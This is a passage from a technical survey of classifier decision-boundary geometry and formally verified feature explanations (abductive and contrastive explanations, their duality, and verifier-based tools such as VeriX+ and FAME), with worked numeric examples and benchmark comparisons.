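For wider networks, the only evidence comes from samples. Beise and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Fawzi and colleagues on networks trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, in which an algorithm found paths between images of the same predicted class. These paths show that the sampled images lie in the same connected part of their class region, but the region could still have other parts.

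### How close the boundary is, and how curved

Paiton and colleagues measured boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, for two versions of ResNet, a common type of image classifier. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would alter its predicted class. They then repeated the search for up to 50 directions, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They also tested 100 random directions within the space these directions span.

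The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each added direction and usually changed smoothly between directions. In networks with ordinary training, a person would barely notice the change needed to cross the boundary even in the fiftieth direction. The boundary around these images is close in many independent directions, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to change their class) are rare, isolated points.

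In the simpler network of our running example, the boundary is close to the point (1.3, 1.4) in only one of two perpendicular directions. The nearest boundary point is (1.2, 1.3), about 0.14 away. If we move perpendicular to that direction, raising one feature and lowering the other by the same amount, the class stays "high" all the way to the edge of the square.

A search like this gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If changing an image by some distance alters its class, the line between the two images crosses the boundary, so the boundary must lie within that distance. But a better search might find a closer crossing. For (1.3, 1.4), a search that changes only x1 finds a crossing 0.2 away and misses the nearer one. The finding that boundaries are close therefore holds for the images tested, however good the search was, but it is harder to show that a boundary is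 far away.

This matters for the comparison with adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples labeled with their correct classes. Paiton and colleagues found larger distances after adversarial training, but part of the difference could arise if the search works less well on those networks. Ruling this out would require proofs that no closer crossing exists.

For 50 of the images, they measured curvature at surrounding boundary points, using principal curvatures, which describe how strongly a surface bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. With ordinary training, it bent away on average. Adversarial training made it flatter. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature more than the architecture or accuracy did. The curvature results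 are for networks with ELU activations instead of ReLU.

For most classes, adversarial training also made the nearby boundaries lead to a wider mix of other classes. The exceptions were birds and ships.

### The size of the boundary

Another way to describe a boundary is by its total size, which is a length in two dimensions and an area in three. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) call this size the volume of the boundary in higher dimensions. They estimate it from the volume of a thin tube, the set of all points within a small distance of the boundary, because the two volumes are roughly proportional.

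We can test the idea on the running network. The three sides of its boundary have lengths 1, 0.71 and 1, for a total of 2.71. The points within 0.01 of the boundary form a strip 0.02 wide, with an area of about 0.054, which is 1.35% of the square. If 1.35% of randomly picked points fell in the strip, we could work backwards to a boundary length of about 2.7.

For a real network, Burfitt and colleagues pick random points and run an adversarial attack on each one, a quick search for a small change that alters the class. A point is in the tube if the attack succeeds, but it may still be in the tube if the attack fails, so missed crossings make the boundary look smaller than it is. In networks trained for a long time, the attack missed more crossings at points far from the training data, so comparisons between networks are more reliable near the data.

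Researchers varied the dropout rate, the share of neurons temporarily switched off at each training step, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images. Among convolutional networks, a type designed for images, those with smaller boundaries were more accurate on new images. For fully connected networks, the relationship depended on the data and the training method, so a small boundary does not always indicate a good classifier.

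### The boundaries of language models

A language model also fits the definition of a classifier if we treat each possible output text as a class. *Decision Potential Surface* puts the number of classes at about 10^169,790 for a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters, which outputs one of 151,936 tokens (words or parts of words) at each of up to 32,768 steps.

The paper defines a prompt as being on the boundary if its two most probable outputs are equally probable. It defines the decision potential as the squared difference between the log probabilities of these two outputs, which is zero exactly on the boundary. Computing this directly would require comparing every possible output, so the paper uses the two most probable of K outputs sampled from the model.

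The result is exact if the sample contains the true top two outputs. By one of the paper's theorems, if each has a probability of at least 1%, 369 draws are enough to include both with 95% confidence. Long texts can require far more draws. If the two most probable outputs each have a probability of one in a billion, the same guarantee requires about 3.7 billion draws.

The method was tested on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The true values could not be computed, so the tests compared estimates from smaller samples with reference values from samples of 20,000 outputs. The estimates approached the reference values as K grew, but both could miss the same improbable outputs. With 10,000 draws, the error was below 64 in 90% of cases. Because the potential is a squared difference, an error of 64 near the boundary could make two equally probable outputs look as if one were about 3,000 times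 as probable as the other.

The same paper also maps the potential over sets of prompts. For harmful requests, the models' maps were smoother and lower after safety training than before it. Training a model to forget the Harry Potter books, without also training it on text it should remember, made its map jagged even for unrelated prompts. The heights on these maps come from the models, but the shapes between the prompts come partly from the drawing method, which flattens the prompts onto a plane and fills in the gaps.

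Prompts are also discrete, so a low potential does not show that a similar prompt would get a different answer. Tied answers can have the same meaning. For example, two refusals that differ in one word count as two classes, so a prompt that makes them equally probable is on the boundary even though the model would refuse either way.

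## Which features are enough to guarantee a decision?

A class region can consist of millions of polyhedra, too many to show to someone who asks about a single decision. An abductive explanation describes a simpler set inside the region by fixing some features at their current values and letting the others take any value in their domains. If every input in this set has the same class, the fixed features are enough to guarantee the decision.

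### Guaranteeing a class and changing it

Let ℱ = {1, …, m} be the set of features and (s, c) the instance. A set A of features is a weak abductive explanation if

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xi = si for every i in A) → κ(x) = c.

In words, every input that agrees with s on the features in A has class c. The set of all features always meets this condition, because only s agrees with s on every feature, but it is useless as an explanation. An abductive explanation (AXp) must therefore also be subset-minimal, meaning that none of its proper subsets meets the condition.

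A contrastive explanation is about changing the class. A set B of features is a weak contrastive explanation if

∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xi = si for every i not in B) and κ(x) ≠ c.

Changing only the features in B can change the predicted class. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a subset-minimal set with this property.

In the Boolean example, the instance (1,0,0) has one AXp, {2,3}, and two CXps, {2} and {3}. Changing x2 gives (1,1,0) and changing x3 gives (1,0,1), both of which have class 1.

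A CXp guarantees only that some new values of its features change the class, not that all do, and it doesn't specify which ones. For (1.3, 1.4) in the running network, {1} is a CXp because lowering x1 to 1.1 changes the class to "low", but lowering it only to 1.2 or raising it leaves the class "high".

### Prime implicants and abduction

The definition of an AXp has two origins. One is Boolean logic, where a prime implicant is a minimal combination of values that forces a formula to be true. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses this concept to define a "prime-implicant explanation" of a decision as a prime implicant that matches the instance.

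The same paper proposed another kind of explanation, called a minimum-cardinality explanation. For a "yes" decision, this is a smallest set of the instance's positive features that keeps the answer "yes" when all other features are negative. In one example, a classifier admits a student who has work experience and good grades, passed the entrance exam, and is applying for the first time. Work experience and good grades are enough for admission even if the other two features are negative.

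This test tries only one combination of values for the other features. That is enough in a monotone classifier, where making a feature positive never turns a "yes" into a "no", so a "yes" with all the other features negative remains a "yes" whatever values they take. Image classifiers are not monotone. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels that a ResNet classifier labels "ladybug" when a masking value replaces all the others. Restoring at most 20 more pixels of the original photograph changes the class to "adolescent newt". An AXp's guarantee covers every value of the free pixels, so restoring some of them cannot change the class.

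*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) reaches the same definition through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. The observation is the predicted class, the hypotheses are the feature values, and the background knowledge is the classifier written as a set of constraints. This version doesn't require yes-or-no features, so it applies directly to neural networks with numerical inputs.

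Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call an AXp a "sufficient reason". They call it a "necessary reason" if it is the only sufficient reason for its decision. In a 2022 paper, Darwiche and Ji instead use "necessary reason" for a CXp, as Ignatiev and colleagues note in their work on counterfactuals. For (1,0,0), the necessary reason is {2,3} in the 2020 sense, while {2} and {3} are both necessary reasons in the 2022 sense.

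### The deletion algorithm

A simple way to find one AXp is to start with every feature fixed and try to free them one at a time. If the remaining fixed values still guarantee the class, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again. For (1,0,0), this takes three checks:

| Feature to free | Values still fixed | Inputs that fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | (0,0,0), (1,0,0): both class 0 | x1 stays free |
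| x2 | x3 = 0 | four inputs, including (1,1,0) with class 1 | fix x2 again |
| x3 | x2 = 0 | four inputs, including (1,0,1) with class 1 | fix x3 again |

The features still fixed at the end are {2,3}. One pass is enough because freeing more features can only add inputs to check. If the guarantee fails when the program frees x2, it would also fail later, with fewer features fixed.

The algorithm calls a verifier once per feature. If a call times out, the algorithm can keep that feature fixed. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) points out that the result is still a weak abductive explanation, though it may include unnecessary features.

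To find a CXp, the program starts with every feature free and tries fixing them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if the class can still change. For (1,0,0), the order x1, x2, x3 gives {3}, while starting with x3 gives {2}.

The order can also affect the size of the AXp we find. Take the instance (1,1,1), which has class 1 because x3 = 1 and also because x1 and x2 are both 1. If we try to free x1 first, then x2 and then x3, we get {3}. If we start with x3, we get {1,2}. Both sets are subset-minimal, but {3} is the smallest AXp.

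Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva also give an algorithm that always finds a smallest AXp. Whenever a candidate set fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, an input that agrees with the instance on the candidate set but has another class. Any set that guarantees the class must contain at least one feature on which the counterexample differs from the instance. The program records these differing features for each counterexample, then checks a smallest set that includes at least one feature from every record. The first set to pass is a smallest AXp, because every smaller set has no feature from at least one record. This can take exponentially many checks, so programs usually compute a subset-minimal set instead.

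### The duality between the two kinds

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of those sets. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the AXps of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. The result builds on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis.

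For (1,0,0), a hitting set of {2} and {3} must contain both 2 and 3, which gives the AXp {2,3}. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of {2,3} are {2} and {3}.

The proof starts from the fact that the two formulas are negations of each other. If the features in A do not guarantee the class, some input agrees with s on A and has another class. This input differs from s only outside A, so the features outside A form a weak contrastive explanation. Conversely, if altering features outside A can change the class, A does not guarantee it.

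Suppose fixing the features in A guarantees the class. If A shared no features with some CXp, all of that CXp's features would be free to vary, and altering them could change the class. This contradicts the guarantee, so A must contain at least one feature from every CXp.

Now suppose that A hits every CXp but does not guarantee the class. Then the features outside A form a weak contrastive explanation. Removing unnecessary features from it leaves a CXp that A does not hit, which is again a contradiction. The sets that guarantee the class are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the CXps, and the minimal ones are the AXps. Exchanging the roles of AXps and CXps proves the other half.

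It follows that a feature is a CXp by itself exactly when it belongs to every AXp. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature occurs in some AXp exactly when it occurs in some CXp. Researchers call such features relevant to the decision. In the Boolean example, x1 is irrelevant for (1,0,0) but relevant for (1,1,1).

The duality holds only for CXps that allow a change to any other class. With three or more classes, a program can also compute a contrastive explanation of why the classifier did not choose one particular alternative, but the duality does not cover it.

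### Listing every explanation

The duality also gives a way to list all the explanations of a decision. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, describe an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a new minimal hitting set of the AXps found so far. If altering only the proposed features can change the class, they form a CXp. If not, the other features guarantee the class, and the deletion algorithm reduces them to an AXp. This AXp is new because every known AXp shares a feature with the proposed set and this one does not.

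For (1,1,1), the algorithm runs as follows:

| Known AXps | Proposed set | Can altering it change the class? | What the program adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the empty set | no | AXp {3} |
| {3} | {3} | no, (1,1,0) has class 1 | AXp {1,2} |
| {3}, {1,2} | {1,3} | yes, (0,1,0) has class 0 | CXp {1,3} |
| {3}, {1,2} | {2,3} | yes, (1,0,0) has class 0 | CXp {2,3} |

There are no other minimal hitting sets to propose, so both lists are complete.

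CXps are generally easier to list than AXps. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) note that programs can list CXps directly, while every known method for listing AXps also computes CXps. For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can find all CXps in polynomial time, which is not true of AXps. Once all the CXps are known, any smallest hitting set of them is a smallest AXp. Finding such a set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern optimisation solvers can do it in practice.

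A list of CXps can reveal a flaw in a classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted decision trees to tell real MNIST digits from computer-generated ones. For a real image of a 6, many of the CXps were single pixels near the edge, so changing any one of them could change the class. The generator sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to treat them as a sign of a fake. CXps also helped to explain SHAP's scores. Across 100 images, about 40% of SHAP's most important pixels also appeared in small CXps, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

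### One decision, many explanations

Real decisions can have many AXps. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all of them for every instance in six datasets, again using boosted trees. The average number of AXps per decision was 1.8 for a loan dataset and 59.2 for the German credit dataset.

Any one of these explanations can be correct and still misleading. Darwiche and Hirth describe a university classifier that admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and have at least one of the following: a previous application, good grades, work experience or a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown, but has no work experience and has not applied before. Her admission has two AXps. One consists of her exam result and her grades, and the other of her exam result and her hometown. If the university reports only the first, its explanation is true but leaves out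 that, because of her hometown, she would have been admitted even with bad grades.

Darwiche and Hirth address this by reporting the "complete reason", which joins all the AXps with "or". Susan's complete reason is that she passed the exam and has either good grades or a rich hometown. This shows that good grades and a rich hometown can replace each other, but a complete reason with 59 AXps may be too long to read.

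Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, discuss two shorter answers. One is to report a smallest AXp, but this doesn't help Susan, because both of hers have two features. The other is formal feature attribution, which scores each feature by how often it occurs:

score of feature i = (number of AXps that contain i) / (number of all AXps).

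Susan's exam result scores 1, her grades and hometown score 0.5 each, and the other two features score 0. The hometown's relevance is now visible, because a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

SHAP does not have this property. Marques-Silva gives an example in which the only relevant feature has a SHAP score of zero, while two irrelevant ones have non-zero scores. For (1,0,0) in the Boolean example, if all eight inputs are equally likely, the exact SHAP score of x1 is 1/12, although x1 is irrelevant. The score is positive because class 1 is more common among inputs with x1 = 1 than among all inputs, which is a fact about the classifier's average behaviour and has no bearing on what guarantees this decision.

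Formal feature attribution loses information too. For (1,1,1), the AXps are {3} and {1,2}, so all three features score 0.5, even though only x3 is enough by itself. The scores also don't show which features work together and which can replace each other.

These scores are also hard to compute. Yu and colleagues prove that finding them is #P-hard even when all the CXps are known and each contains only two features. We can draw such CXps as the edges of a graph whose points are the features. The AXps are then the minimal sets of points that touch every edge, and counting those sets is #P-complete. Their program therefore estimates the scores from the AXps it has found so far. It starts by searching for CXps, which produces a varied set of AXps early on, and switches to searching for AXps directly when new ones become rare.

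### Explanations that hold only nearby

The AXps so far cover the whole feature space, including inputs very different from the instance. For (1.3, 1.4) in the running network, the only AXp is {1,2}, because either feature can produce "low" if it falls far enough. This says only that both features matter. Huang and Marques-Silva define a distance-restricted explanation, which considers only inputs within a distance ε of the instance. The condition for a weak abductive explanation becomes

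∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xi = si for every i in A, and ‖x − s‖ ≤ ε) → κ(x) = c,

where ‖x − s‖ is the distance between x and s. The condition for a weak contrastive explanation changes in the same way. The duality still holds, and the same proof works.

Suppose each input can move by at most ε. The class of (1.3, 1.4) stays "high" as long as h1 + h2 remains above 0.5. The sum starts at 0.7 and falls fastest when every free feature decreases.

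| ε | Lowest h1 + h2 with both free | Lowest h1 + h2 with one fixed | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.65 | the empty set | none |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.55 | {1} and {2} | {1,2} |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.45 | {1,2} | {1} and {2} |

Below 0.1, no feature needs to be fixed. From 0.1 up to but not including 0.2, fixing either feature is enough, and from 0.2 upwards, both must be fixed. At exactly 0.1 and 0.2, the lowest sum is 0.5, and the tie rule gives "low".

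Here the number of AXps falls from two at ε = 0.15 to one at ε = 0.25, although Huang and Marques-Silva remark that it never falls as ε grows. They do prove that any set of features that can change the class within a small distance can also change it within a larger one. A guarantee for a larger distance therefore also holds for a smaller one, though it may include more features than necessary there.

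The distance measure matters too. If ε limits the total movement of both inputs, the sum falls by at most ε, however the movement is divided. No feature needs to be fixed when ε is below 0.2, and both do when it is 0.2 or more, so no value of ε requires fixing exactly one. An explanation may therefore be short because of the choice of ε or distance measure as much as because of the classifier, and it is hard to interpret unless it states both ε and the measure.

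Formally, an adversarial example is any input within distance ε of the instance that has another class. The features that differ between the two form a weak contrastive explanation. For the instance (1.3, 1.4) and ε = 0.15, the input (1.2, 1.3) is an adversarial example that differs in both features, which gives the CXp {1,2}. An AXp is a minimal set of features that we must fix to rule out every adversarial example within ε. If no adversarial example exists within ε, the AXp is empty.

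Each check in the deletion algorithm is thus a search for an adversarial example with some features fixed, so Huang and Marques-Silva compute explanations with existing tools for testing robustness (the absence of adversarial examples). The tool must let the user fix chosen inputs, and it must be able to prove that no adversarial example exists, because a search can miss one and make a feature seem safe to free when it isn't.

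## How does a computer prove such a guarantee, and for how large a network?

In each step of the deletion algorithm, a verifier searches for a counterexample. It combines the network's equations, the values of the fixed features, the ranges of the free ones and the condition that another class wins. The fixed features are sufficient if the verifier proves that no input satisfies all of these, and insufficient if it finds one.

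With ten classes, "another class wins" covers nine conditions, one for each rival class. The guarantee holds only if all nine are impossible.

For example, the running network classifies (1.6, 1.2) as "high", with a score of 0.8 against 0.5. To test whether x1 = 1.6 is enough by itself, the verifier looks for a solution to

x1 = 1.6, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2, h1 = max(0, x1 − 1), h2 = max(0, x2 − 1), h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5.

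The last condition uses ≤ because ties go to "low".

### Exact methods

These constraints are all linear except for the two ReLUs, and standard software solves linear constraints quickly. Exact verifiers handle a ReLU by treating its active and inactive states as separate cases.

One way to do this is mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables can only be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. We can then replace h = max(0, z) with a new variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four linear inequalities:

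h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h must equal z. If a = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h must equal 0. For h2, the sum x2 − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the inequalities are h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x2 − 1, h2 ≤ a and h2 ≤ x2 − a. The other neuron needs no new variable, because x1 = 1.6 makes it active with h1 = 0.6.

Another way is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. An SMT solver for neural networks can first solve the linear constraints without the ReLUs. If the solution gives a ReLU the wrong output for its input, the solver corrects the values or splits that neuron into its two cases.

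In the example, one split is enough. If h2 is inactive, the score of "high" is 0.6. If h2 is active, x2 is at least 1 and the score is x2 − 0.4, which is also at least 0.6. The score is above 0.5 in both cases, so x1 = 1.6 guarantees "high". With n undecided neurons there are up to 2^n cases, although solvers can often rule out many of them at once.

### Bounds instead of cases

Linear relaxation takes less computation. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and never splits it into active and inactive cases. The verifier passes these bounds through the layers until it has linear bounds on the class scores. CROWN and DeepPoly are two widely used versions.

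For h2, the best upper line is x2/2. Several lower lines are valid, and the choice among them can decide whether the proof succeeds. If we use h2 ≥ 0, "high" scores at least 0.6 and the proof is complete. The bound h2 ≥ x2 − 1 is also valid, but at x2 = 0 it allows h2 to be −1. We can then prove only that "high" scores at least −0.4, so the verifier must return "unknown".

A common rule is to choose the lower line that leaves less area between it and the ReLU, but here the two areas are equal. Any slope s from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound, h2 ≥ s·(x2 − 1), which proves "high" whenever s is below 0.1. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes and splits neurons into cases when the bounds are still too loose.

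Exact methods and linear relaxation are both sound, meaning they never certify a false guarantee (in exact arithmetic). Exact methods are also complete, so with enough time they can certify every true one. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) proves that with a sound verifier, the features the deletion algorithm leaves fixed always guarantee the class, but that the verifier must also be complete to ensure that none of them is unnecessary.

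Replacing the exact verifier Marabou with DeepPoly increased the average explanation on MNIST from 181 to 331 pixels and cut the time from 175 to 106 seconds. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs, the average explanation grew only from 357 to 385 pixels, and the replacement saved no time. The GTSRB test allowed each pixel to change by only 0.5%, compared with 5% for MNIST, and bounds are tighter over smaller ranges.

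### How hard the problem is

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) gives the computational complexity of several questions about a single decision by a classifier with yes-or-no features.

| Question | Network with no hidden layer | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee the class? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do any k features guarantee the class? | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
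| Does this feature belong to every AXp? | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Does this feature belong to no AXp? | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" is easy to confirm once someone has found a counterexample, but no known method always proves a "yes" quickly. Finding a smallest explanation is even harder, because a program has to search through sets of features and check each set against all inputs. If a widely held assumption in complexity theory is true, no polynomial number of verifier calls is always enough. A decision with n features can have on the order of 2^n/√n AXps, so listing them all is not a practical alternative.

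The third question is easy because it is the same as asking whether the feature by itself is a CXp. For a yes-or-no feature, checking this takes one extra run of the network.

A network with no hidden layer is easier to explain because each feature contributes to the score separately. A program can calculate how much each feature could lower the winning margin, then let the features with the smallest effects vary as long as their combined effect stays smaller than the margin. Hidden layers let features interact, so their separate effects can't just be added together.

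### From single features to batches

The 2018 paper by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva handled only very small networks. According to Wu and colleagues, the networks had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and distinguished between two MNIST digits.

VeriX runs the deletion algorithm on larger image classifiers, with one check per pixel and a limit on how far each pixel can change. It starts with the pixels that seem to matter least. To find them, it sets each pixel to zero or inverts it, and measures how much the score of the predicted class falls. On MNIST, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order.

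Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduce VeriX+, which makes three main changes:

- It checks the most likely rival class first. One successful rival is enough to end a check, so this often avoids checking the others.
- It tests features in batches. If the verifier can't free a whole batch, the program divides it in half and tries again.
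- It chooses the order using bounds. For each pixel, it calculates how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel varied within the allowed distance, and starts with the pixels that have the least effect.

The table shows the average results for two convolutional networks as each change is added to the previous ones.

| Method | MNIST pixels | MNIST seconds | GTSRB pixels | GTSRB seconds |
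|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 105.7 | 439.2 | 569.0 | 1,897.6 |
| Likely rivals first | 105.7 | 398.9 | 569.0 | 1,312.7 |
| Batches | 105.7 | 46.3 | 569.0 | 394.0 |
| Order based on bounds | 100.8 | 42.0 | 355.8 | 251.0 |

Testing features in batches saves the most time. It does not change the explanation, because the program still considers the features in the same order. Two checks are enough if the program can free every feature, but if it can free none, batches take more checks than testing features one by one. The new order makes the explanations smaller, especially on GTSRB.

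A large explanation can also be a sign that the network has misclassified the input. For a fully connected MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correctly classified images and 399 for misclassified ones.

### Why features cannot always be freed together

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is unsound to test each feature separately and in parallel, then free all those that pass, although this could save more time. For the instance (1.3, 1.4) of the running network, with a distance limit of 0.15, we can free either feature alone but not both.

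Suppose a program has already freed some features. If freeing one more produces a counterexample, that feature must stay fixed whatever the program frees later. The program can therefore identify many necessary features in parallel.

FAME uses linear relaxation to check the combined effect of a batch. For each rival class i, the relaxation gives a linear upper bound on the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. Let b_i be the value of this bound at the instance, and let c_ij be the most that feature j can add to it. Because the bound is linear, the effects of different features add up. The batch certificate for a set A of features is

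Φ(A) = the largest value, over all rivals i, of b_i + (the sum of c_ij for every j in A).

If Φ(A) is negative, no rival can win even if all the features in A vary at once.

For (1.3, 1.4), both neurons stay active within a distance of 0.15, so the bound is exact. The score of "low" minus the score of "high" is 2.5 − x1 − x2, which is −0.2 at the instance. Freeing a feature can add up to 0.15 to this difference. The certificate is −0.05 with one feature free and 0.1 with both free, so the program can free either feature but not both.

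Boumazouza and colleagues also accept a certificate of exactly zero, which is unsafe if ties go to the rival. If the distance is 0.1 instead, the certificate for both features is zero, but the two scores tie at (1.2, 1.3), where the running network gives "low".

Choosing the largest batch is a version of the knapsack problem. Each rival has a limit of −b_i, and every freed feature uses up part of each limit. With three or more classes, finding the largest batch is NP-hard, so FAME adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose largest share of any limit is smallest. In tests with a single batch, this left six to nine more features fixed on average than an exact solver did, but it was 9 to 13 times as fast.

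The bounds are loose if every feature can vary at once, so FAME also computes them for inputs that differ from the instance in at most m features. This is enough to certify a batch of up to m features. After freeing a batch, FAME recomputes the bounds and looks for another, then tests the remaining features individually. The resulting explanation is minimal only with respect to these bounds. To obtain a true AXp, FAME passes the features that are still fixed to VeriX+, run with an exact verifier.

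### Does FAME improve on VeriX+?

The next table compares VeriX+ alone with this combined method on four networks. "FC" means fully connected and "CNN" convolutional. All figures are averages per image.

| Network | Features, VeriX+ | Features, FAME and VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX+ | Seconds, FAME and VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.16 | 224.41 | 13.87 | 13.72 |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.78 | 113.53 | 56.72 | 33.75 |
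| GTSRB-FC | 313.42 | 332.66 | 56.18 | 9.26 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.28 | 322.42 | 185.03 | 138.12 |

The combined method was faster on all four networks, though only barely on MNIST-FC. Boumazouza and colleagues also report "consistent gains" in explanation size in their abstract, but on GTSRB-FC the explanations grew by about 6%. This can happen even if both methods return true AXps, because they free the features in different orders.

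The gains in size may also depend on how VeriX+ was run in this comparison. In the original VeriX+ paper, its explanations averaged 100.8 pixels on MNIST-CNN with the same allowed distance, fewer than either figure here.

### Making the network smaller

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up each check by running it on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly and give each merged neuron a range of values wide enough to cover all the neurons it replaces. Any guarantee that holds for the smaller network also holds for the original.

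We can try this on the running network by merging h1 and h2. If each input of the instance (1.8, 1.9) can move by 0.1, h1 lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and h2 lies between 0.8 and 1. The merged neuron therefore ranges from 0.7 to 1. It counts twice, so "high" scores between 1.4 and 2. That score is always above 0.5, which proves the guarantee.

If x1 is 1.6 and x2 is free, h1 is 0.6 but h2 can be anything from 0 to 1. The merged neuron then ranges from 0 to 1 and the score of "high" from 0 to 2, so the proof fails even though the guarantee is true.

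When a proof fails, the program takes the counterexample from the smaller network and runs it through the original. If the class changes there too, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise, the program separates some of the merged neurons and tries the proof again. If necessary, it continues until it is back at the original network, so it ends with the same explanation as ordinary deletion.

Compared with testing one feature at a time on the full network, this reduced the average time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB. It also gives smaller explanations when time is limited. After 100 seconds on MNIST, it had reduced the explanation to 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method. The tests did not include the batches of VeriX+.

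Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors, a popular method that chooses features by sampling. Anchors took about half a second per MNIST image, while their method took two minutes. However, only 25% of the Anchors explanations on MNIST, and 3% on CIFAR-10, were enough to guarantee the class.

### Networks that are easier to explain

Another approach is to choose an architecture that makes the proofs easier. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results:

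score = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn).

With two classes, the sign of a single score can determine the class. In the running example, subtracting the score of "low" from the score of "high" gives this single score, −0.5 + h1 + h2.

For (1.6, 1.2), this score is 0.3. Over the whole feature space, x1 can lower it by up to 0.6 and x2 by up to 0.2. We can therefore free x2 but not x1, so {1} is the only AXp. As in a network with no hidden layer, freeing the features with the smallest effects first always gives a smallest AXp.

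Each fi is itself a neural network, so finding its lowest value requires a verifier. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) calculate upper and lower limits for each feature's effect and narrow them only until the order of the features is clear. These checks can run in parallel, and each involves only one small network. A binary search through the ordered features then finds where to stop, which takes about ten checks of the full model for a thousand features.

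The new method was compared with ordinary deletion on three datasets, using two feature orders. On a breast cancer dataset, it found explanations averaging 4 features in 36 seconds, while deletion left about 16 features after more than 600 seconds. On FICO HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, its explanations were also smaller, but it took 318 seconds, compared with 146 and 250 for the two versions of deletion.

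People often interpret additive models by plotting each fi at sample points, but the samples can miss a narrow dip. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per check, only 31% of the resulting explanations passed verification on a second credit dataset, and only 25% on FICO HELOC.

The main drawback of these models is that features cannot interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a smallest explanation becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again for additive models whose components can each use several features, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per component.

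Adding the worst case of each component can underestimate the total, because a feature can affect two components in opposite ways. In one example, changing x2 from 0 to 1 raises one component from −2 to 3 and lowers another from 3 to −2. The total is 1 either way, so it is safe to free x2, but adding the two worst cases gives −4.

The paper offers two solutions to this. One is to add the worst cases anyway, which is sound but can fix more features than necessary. The other is to design the model so that interacting features form small separate groups, and to treat each group as one component. The second method found smaller explanations than ordinary deletion on all nine datasets tested and was faster on seven. On HELOC, its explanations used 21% of the features on average and took 12 minutes, while the better deletion order used 55% and took 50 minutes.

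Larger groups of features can make a model more accurate but harder to explain. For a model of bicycle rentals, accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0% when the limit rose from two to four features per component, but the algorithm had much more difficulty finishing. Developers must choose this kind of architecture before training, so these methods cannot explain an existing network of a different type.

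### The largest networks so far

Many of the networks in these comparisons are small. The two fully connected networks in the FAME tests have only 20 hidden neurons each, although their inputs contain 784 and 3,072 numbers.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tested ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. Each colour value could change by at most 2/255. VeriX+ with an exact verifier ran out of time or memory, but FAME's bounds alone produced explanations. A single batch freed 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeatedly recomputing the bounds raised this to 476 pixels and took about 32 minutes per image.

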